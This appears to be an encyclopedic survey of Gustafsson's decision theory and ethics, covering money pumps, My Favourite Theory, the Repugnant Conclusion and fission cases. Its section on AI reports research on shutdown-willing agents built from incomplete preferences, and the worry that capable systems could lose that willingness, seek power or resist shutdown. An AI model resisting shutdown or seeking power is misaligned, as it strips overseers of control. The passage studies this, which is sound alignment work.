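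Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent picks from the plans now acceptable to it one that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another of those plans. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, and he extends the result to many cases where chance affects the outcome. He also shows that an agent that uses backward induction without remembering its earlier options can still do worse than it needed to.

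These proofs don't require transitive preferences. Petersen assumes only Strong Acyclicity, the condition that Gustafsson can defend without Completeness. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura had shown that preferences satisfy this condition exactly when their gaps can be filled in to give a complete and transitive ranking. Together with Yves Sprumont, they also claimed that the condition is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps. Gustafsson rejects that claim and cites his money pump against incomplete preferences as a counterexample. Whether the counterexample succeeds depends on whether a rational agent may let past options influence its choices.

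### The case against resolute choice

Letting past plans or options count in this way is a form of resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in the 1980s. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. The mildest, which he calls the Conservative Approach, is close to Thornley's policy. Under it, you follow the plan you adopted unless you prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that if rationality required this, his argument for Completeness would fail.

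His objection concerns the fourth offer. Suppose you planned to refuse everything and keep the apple. When you made that plan, you didn't prefer it to one that ends with B−. You passed over B− only because you could have had B, which is no longer available. Gustafsson argues that taking B− now would therefore not be irrational, even though it would make your refusal of the orange a moment earlier look foolish.

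This is a reasonable defence of Decision-Tree Separability, but it doesn't remove the odd result that someone who is certain she will turn down B− must still pay ten cents at the start to guard against a mistake she won't make. If that seems wrong, the problem could be Decision-Tree Separability or one of the other three principles, and Thornley's policy gives a reason to suspect Decision-Tree Separability.

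The other versions of resolute choice are also meant to help people with cyclic preferences. In one, you keep to a plan even though you now prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against a preference that already takes into account everything you care about. In the other, you change your preferences to fit the plan. He replies that if you have to give up your preferences to escape exploitation, that only supports the view that they were irrational.

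Gustafsson points out that making yourself unable to break a plan is a further option, beyond adopting the plan. Odysseus could have himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens, but someone facing a money pump may have no such option. If they did, the exploiter could make it too expensive to be worth using.

You could also care about sticking to your plans for its own sake. An example from the economist Mark Machina seems to show how the past can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes, and she isn't giving weight to an option that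 is no longer available. He argues that a plan gives you no such reason to stick to it once your reasons for making it have lapsed.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory, and that an agent could look at the whole series of offers in advance. His later pumps already allow for such foresight. Decision-Tree Separability does not require forgetfulness either, because you can remember that you once had a free apple and still think that this has no bearing on what to do now.

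### What the argument implies for AI

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that Thornley and Gustafsson are asking different questions. Thornley asks only whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and takes no position on whether rationality requires them. This makes Decision-Tree Separability much less important to him. An artificial agent that followed his policy would lose nothing in the Precaution Money Pump, even if a philosopher could fault its reasoning at the fourth offer, so the threat of exploitation would be a poor reason to expect such agents to end up with complete preferences.

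Thornley's interest is partly practical, because he has proposed using gaps to build an AI system that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. Suppose a system had a gap between being shut down today and next year. It would not prefer the later date, and a small reward for delaying wouldn't change that. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that gaps make an agent choose strategies that leave it worse off by its own preferences. If they were right, a capable system might have to lose its gaps, and with them its willingness to shut down. Petersen wrote his proofs to answer this objection.

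Another worry is that the policy might slowly remove the gaps. An agent that has turned down the orange will afterwards always choose the apple over B−, as if it preferred the apple. Over many choices, it might come to behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the Trammelling Concern and illustrates his answer with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, you can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay, since it could just as well have set out for the water.

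That answer covers agents that know what choices may lie ahead. For an agent that doesn't, Petersen proves that no gaps disappear unless new options turn up, and that even then some always remain. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely moves all of the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan. The objection matters for the shutdown proposal, which needs a system that stays willing to shut down as time passes. Even if every option is open to the system at the start, as it was to Petersen's mule, a developer also has to worry about what the system will do later.

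Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Gustafsson's book the most extensive version of the argument that rational agents must maximize expected utility. They go further than Thornley, using his policy and Petersen's proofs to argue that rationality doesn't require Completeness at all. The proofs can't establish this alone, because Gustafsson had already granted that a requirement to stick to plans would block his argument. He objected that breaking the plan isn't irrational. But the proofs show that an agent can take past options into account without losing anything by it, which makes it harder to say why a rational agent shouldn't.

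Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see reasons to want AI systems with incomplete preferences. They note that people often can't rank political freedom against material security, for instance when deciding whether to emigrate, and worry that a system with complete preferences might steer people towards particular careers or kinds of society before they had formed a preference of their own. Systems that maximize utility may also seek power and resist being shut down.

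*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces a similar problem to the human preference data that developers use to train AI systems. (Non-Archimedean utilities let some things matter infinitely more than others, which violates Continuity.) Developers typically ask people which of two answers they prefer and don't let them say they can't compare the two. A perfectly rational person with competing values then has to pick an answer, and can look less rational than she is. The paper abandons Completeness for such cases.

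## Moral uncertainty, population ethics and personal identity

Gustafsson's work in ethics uses many of the same tools as his work on preferences. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true can face a problem much like a money pump, even if each theory is consistent on its own.

### Following your favourite moral theory

Suppose you are 60% confident in one moral theory and 40% confident in another, and they disagree about what you should do. The policy known as My Favourite Theory is to follow the theory you find more credible. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argued for this policy in *In defence of my favourite theory*.

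The standard objection is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose you must choose between a bold option and a safe one, which have these values:

| | Theory 1 (60%) | Theory 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold option | 5 | 1 |
| Safe option | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory implies that one should choose the bold option. That option is only slightly better than the safe one if Theory 1 is true, but much worse if Theory 2 is. Its expected moral value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the safe option.

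This calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same in both theories, but moral theories don't include a rate for converting between their units. For example, total utilitarians want the largest sum of well-being, while average utilitarians want the highest average. In a world of eight billion people, giving one person an extra unit of well-being adds one to the total but only one eight-billionth to the average. If you treat those units as equal, the average view hardly ever affects your decision, and any other conversion rate looks arbitrary.

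My Favourite Theory needs no exchange rate. Gustafsson and Torpman argued that it also leads to consistent choices over time, whereas some rivals are open to moral versions of money pumps. One rival is to choose whichever option is most likely to be right. Suppose you are equally confident in three theories. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. A ranks above B on two of the three theories, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so this rule produces the same kind of cycle as in the example of the professor with three contracts.

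Another objection concerns how to count theories. William MacAskill imagines someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but unsure how much more. She divides her confidence among so many versions that she has more confidence in utilitarianism than in any one of them. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow utilitarianism, even if doing so conflicted with every version of prioritarianism. Gustafsson replies that if it's right to treat these versions as a single theory, they can be treated that way under My Favourite Theory too. If the objection is instead that utilitarianism is unlikely to be right, it relies on the rival policy that leads to cycles.

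### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson later turned against the policy. In *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (2022), he describes someone who is equally confident in two theories and knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Suppose that reading the paper will raise your confidence in that theory to 60%, and that you will then face one of two choices:

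| The paper supports | Your options | Value on Theory 1 | Value on Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Whatever is in the paper, you will have a favourite theory on which the bold option is better, so you will choose that option if you follow My Favourite Theory.

If Theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it. The expected value of always choosing the bold option is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on Theory 1 and, by symmetry, also 3.4 on Theory 2. Always choosing the safe option has a value of 4 on both. So before you open the paper, you know that your policy will lead you to carry out a plan that is worse in expectation whichever theory is true. This calculation involves no comparison of units between the two theories.

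Gustafsson gives a longer example in which an independent random event determines your options. This avoids having them depend on the content of a philosophy paper, which may seem odd. With the same change in confidence, My Favourite Theory leads to a plan worth 5.3 on each theory when one worth 6 is available.

Choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it would avoid the problem, but Gustafsson rejects such resolute choice here, as he does with money pumps. It would mean ignoring the moral evidence in the paper, and he sees no reason why plans made at one particular time should have special authority later.

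The problem also affects other methods that avoid comparing stakes, such as scoring each theory's options by rank, or rescaling the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for each. Without an exchange rate, the original choice involves only two theories with opposite recommendations, one slightly more credible than the other. Gustafsson finds it hard to see how a conscientious person could fail to follow the more credible one. This step is a judgement, unlike the arithmetic, which is beyond dispute. The argument also relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the disputed principle behind his case for complete preferences.

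### The trouble with maximizing expected moral value

Someone who maximizes expected moral value using fixed exchange rates between moral theories will never follow a plan that is worse than an alternative on every theory. But this approach requires some way to set the rates.

Stefan Riedener proposed deriving the rates from the person's own overall judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty. If those judgements satisfy the axioms of Expected Utility Theory and a dominance condition, they determine the rates. Gustafsson objects that many different sets of judgements satisfy these conditions and lead to different choices, so it is arbitrary which set to adopt. MacAskill and colleagues had also objected that these judgements are what a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to provide.

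Another proposal is that all moral theories measure value on one universal scale. Gustafsson replies that there would then be many versions of utilitarianism that agree about every choice but differ in how much value they assign. One version might assign everything twice as much value as another does. No argument for utilitarianism supports either version over the other, so your confidence in each would be arbitrary, and so would the expected values.

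He nevertheless concludes that maximizing expected moral value may be the best approach available, because fixed rates keep a person's choices consistent even if the rates are arbitrary. Alternatively, he mentions, rationality may require certainty about which moral theory is true, although that doesn't help anyone who isn't certain.

### Bentham's Mugging

Someone who is certain of utilitarianism can lose money because of it, as Gustafsson's (2022) dialogue *Bentham's Mugging* illustrates. A man tells Jeremy Bentham that he will cut off his own finger unless Bentham gives him ten pounds. Bentham believes in doing whatever produces the most utility, and a finger is worth more than ten pounds, so he eventually pays, though only after the man raises the offer to two fingers. Bentham then tries following the rules that would be best if everyone obeyed them, but gives this up when he realises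 they would make him pay for an ethics course that the man doesn't intend to take. Next, he disregards harms that people can still avoid themselves, so the man makes a binding arrangement with a thug to do the cutting. Bentham finally adds an exception for muggings, which protects his money, but he can't explain why the exception holds. Gustafsson's (2026) Swedish translation appeared in *Filosofisk tidskrift*.

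### The Repugnant Conclusion and the fourth category of value

Total utilitarians face a well-known problem when they compare populations of different sizes. Ten billion people at well-being level 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so total utilitarianism implies that the larger population is better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

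One way to avoid it is to subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up. If the critical level is 10, each life at level 1 counts as −9, and the smaller population is far better. But this creates another problem, which appears when we compare a million people in misery with 100 million people whose lives are modestly good:

| Critical level | 1 million people at −100 | 100 million people at 5 |
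|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 million | 500 million |
| 10 | −110 million | −500 million |
| −10 | −90 million | 1,500 million |

With a critical level of 10, the miserable population is better, which is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion. Gustafsson shows that the theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or both, whatever the critical level is.

Critical-range utilitarians use a range of critical levels instead of one. For them, one population is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. If the range runs from −10 to 10, the two populations in the table are incomparable, because each is better at some level. Ten billion people at level 100 and two trillion at level 1 are also incomparable, so the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also avoids the original Sadistic Conclusion, but it still implies that the miserable population is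 not worse than the population with modestly good lives, which is an instance of the Weak Sadistic Conclusion.

Gustafsson answers that the lives at level 5 belong to a fourth category, which he calls undistinguished, alongside good, bad and neutral. In his version of the theory, every level inside the range is undistinguished, levels above it are good, and levels below it are bad. The ranking of the two populations stays the same, but it no longer involves a population of good lives.

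Gustafsson argues that anyone who accepts incomparability already needs the new category, which would make it more than a change of labels. He restated the argument in a 2023 article listed on PhilPeople. Suppose one thing is neutral and another is incomparable with it. If the second thing were good, it would be better than the first. If it were bad, it would be worse, and if it were neutral, the two would be equally good. Since incomparability rules out all three relations, the second thing must be something other than good, bad or neutral.

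That argument is a short proof from standard principles about value. It doesn't show that any human lives are undistinguished, and for that claim Gustafsson relies more on judgement. He suggests that being alive is itself an undistinguished part of every life, so that even a life with nothing good or bad in it, which might seem neutral, would be undistinguished. Rabinowicz proposed a similar theory but allowed for neutral lives.

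The theory still implies one version of the Repugnant Conclusion. According to the theory, a population of a trillion people at level 11, just above the range, is better than one of ten billion at level 100. Gustafsson doesn't find this repugnant if the range is wide, since lives at level 11 are then far better than any bad life.

John Broome raised a different objection to incomparability. Suppose one person's well-being falls from 8 to 3 and a new person is created at level 6. The loss is bad, and adding someone at level 6 seems neutral. Yet the combined change doesn't make the world worse, because its value is −9 at a critical level of 10 but +11 at a critical level of −10. Broome thought that something neutral shouldn't be able to cancel out something bad. Gustafsson agrees but says that the new life is undistinguished rather than neutral, and that undistinguished things do cancel out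 some good and bad.

He also applies the theory to moments within a life. Otherwise, a huge population of people who live for only a few mildly pleasant seconds could be better than any population of long, happy lives. He therefore uses one critical range for moments and another for whole lives, which makes these short lives undistinguished. Enough of them would still be incomparable with many very bad lives. Gustafsson accepts this. *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* was printed with the statement that it "should" seem strange or repugnant, which he later corrected to "shouldn't".

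Some disagreement in population ethics may be unavoidable. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that philosophers have found several sets of attractive conditions and proved that no theory can satisfy all the conditions in any one set, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing among intuitions. In 2021 Gustafsson and 28 co-authors argued that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should no longer be the field's central goal. He returned to the topic in December 2025 with "The Disjunctive Repugnant Conclusion" in *Utilitas*.

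### From dominance to utilitarianism

Incomparability also makes it harder to judge climate policy, which affects who will be born. If we can't compare different populations, we may be unable to say that limiting climate change is better than letting temperatures rise a great deal. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, give this as a reason to assume that any two outcomes can be ranked. They also cite Gustafsson's money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences. Their assumption rules out the theory Gustafsson had defended three years earlier.

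The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for utilitarianism in 1955 that required both individuals and society to satisfy Expected Utility Theory. Gustafsson and colleagues don't assume this. They need three main premises:

- Completeness for certain outcomes: of any two outcomes without risk, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Social dominance: if one policy's outcome is at least as good as another's however chance turns out, the policy is at least as good. If its outcome is also better in some case, the policy is better.
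- Individual dominance: if everyone who might not exist is unaffected, and a single rearrangement of the equally likely cases makes one policy at least as good for everyone certain to exist and better for someone, that policy is better.

They add three technical conditions: it doesn't matter which person has which life, small changes in well-being don't cause jumps in the ranking of outcomes, and in at least one case adding a person leaves the value of an outcome unchanged.

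The following example illustrates individual dominance. A fair coin decides whether Ann will exist:

| | Policy 1: Ann | Policy 1: Bob | Policy 2: Ann | Policy 2: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Tails | Doesn't exist | 7 | Doesn't exist | 1 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an equal chance of 1 or 7 under Policy 1, and of 1 or 9 under Policy 2, so Policy 2 is better. But average utilitarians have to prefer Policy 1, because the expected average is 4 under Policy 1 and only 3 under Policy 2. Policy 2 has the lower average because Bob does well only when Ann also exists, and she brings the average down.

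The proof first shows that people whom a choice doesn't affect can't change which outcome is better. Suppose they could. Outcome U is at least as good as outcome V when some extra people exist, but V is better when they don't. U and V contain the same people apart from this extra group. Now consider three gambles on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | U with the extra people | U without them |
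| Gamble 2 | V with the extra people | U without them |
| Gamble 3 | U with the extra people | V without them |

Social dominance implies that Gamble 1 is at least as good as Gamble 2 and that Gamble 3 is better than Gamble 1, so Gamble 3 is better than Gamble 2. But everyone who is certain to exist has the same chances in Gambles 2 and 3, and the extra people are unaffected. Individual dominance therefore implies that these two gambles are equally good, which contradicts the ranking from social dominance.

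This and the technical conditions imply that the value of an outcome is a sum with one term for each person. The rest of the proof extends the sum to cases involving risk. Adding people at the critical level doesn't change an outcome's value, so the proof can use them to stand in for people who don't exist in that outcome. Suppose two people will exist only on heads and two others only on tails. The tails pair can be replaced by two people who are certain to exist, with the critical level on heads and the original pair's well-being on tails. Individual dominance allows the proof to swap these two people's levels on heads with their levels on tails. All four of the original levels of well-being then occur on heads, where they can be added up.

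The value of a policy with *m* equally likely results is therefore:

(1/*m*) · Σ [φ(*u*) − φ(*c*)]

Here the sum runs over everyone who exists in each result, *u* is a person's lifetime well-being, *c* is the critical level, and φ is an increasing function. Ordinary total utilitarianism is the simplest case. The premises also allow φ to give more weight to people who are worse off, and they don't determine *c*. So they support a family of theories, each with a single critical level, and choosing among them again means accepting either the Repugnant or the Sadistic Conclusion.

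Egalitarians can reject individual dominance. In the example with Ann and Bob, everyone is always equally well off under Policy 1, while under Policy 2 Bob is far better off than Ann if the coin lands heads. An egalitarian might accept worse chances for Bob to avoid that inequality, and the proof depends on the judgement that this would be a mistake.

The Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn released the paper as a discussion paper in October 2023, under the shorter title *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. RePEc lists it only as a working paper, though its list of Gustafsson's publications is missing some recent articles.

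### Surviving as two people

Gustafsson's work on personal identity relies much more on imaginary cases. In Parfit's best-known example, surgeons divide your brain and transplant the halves into two bodies. Both patients, Lefty and Righty, wake up with your memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be you, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet if only one transplant had succeeded, you would seem to have survived, and the success of the other could hardly amount to your death. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

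In a 2018 paper, Gustafsson argued that this reasoning doesn't refute the view Parfit had in mind, that what matters is being identical with someone or other who is alive at the future time. He developed a version of the argument that he thinks does refute it.

Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen then argued, in a paper listed on PhilArchive, that two successors are better for you than one, provided that both have good lives and other things are equal. This rules out the view that you gain nothing from a second successor. It also rules out measuring how well you do by the average of your successors' lives, since a second life as good as the first would leave the average unchanged. An opponent could say that the second transplant benefits only the second patient. The claim also raises a question like those in population ethics: whether many successors with mediocre lives could be better for you than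 one with an excellent life.

Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories and other mental connections. Gustafsson attributed a view of this kind to John Locke in 2010. Critics usually read Locke as saying that you are the same person as someone in the past only if you remember that person's experiences. Thomas Reid objected with the example of an old general who remembers being a young officer but has forgotten the boyhood that the officer remembered. On Gustafsson's reading, the overlapping memories are enough to make the general and the boy the same person.

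In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), Gustafsson criticised the view that you should have special concern for a future person if and only if that person will be psychologically continuous with you. He distinguished versions in which the chain of psychological connections must run in temporal order from versions in which it can go back and forth in time. In the fission case, an operation splits you into two people, Lefty and Righty. If the chain can go backwards, it can run from Lefty back to you and then forward to Righty. Lefty would then have grounds for special concern about Righty's future, even though they have led separate lives since the operation. Requiring temporal order breaks this chain, but it makes what matters depend on when mental states occur as well as how they are connected.
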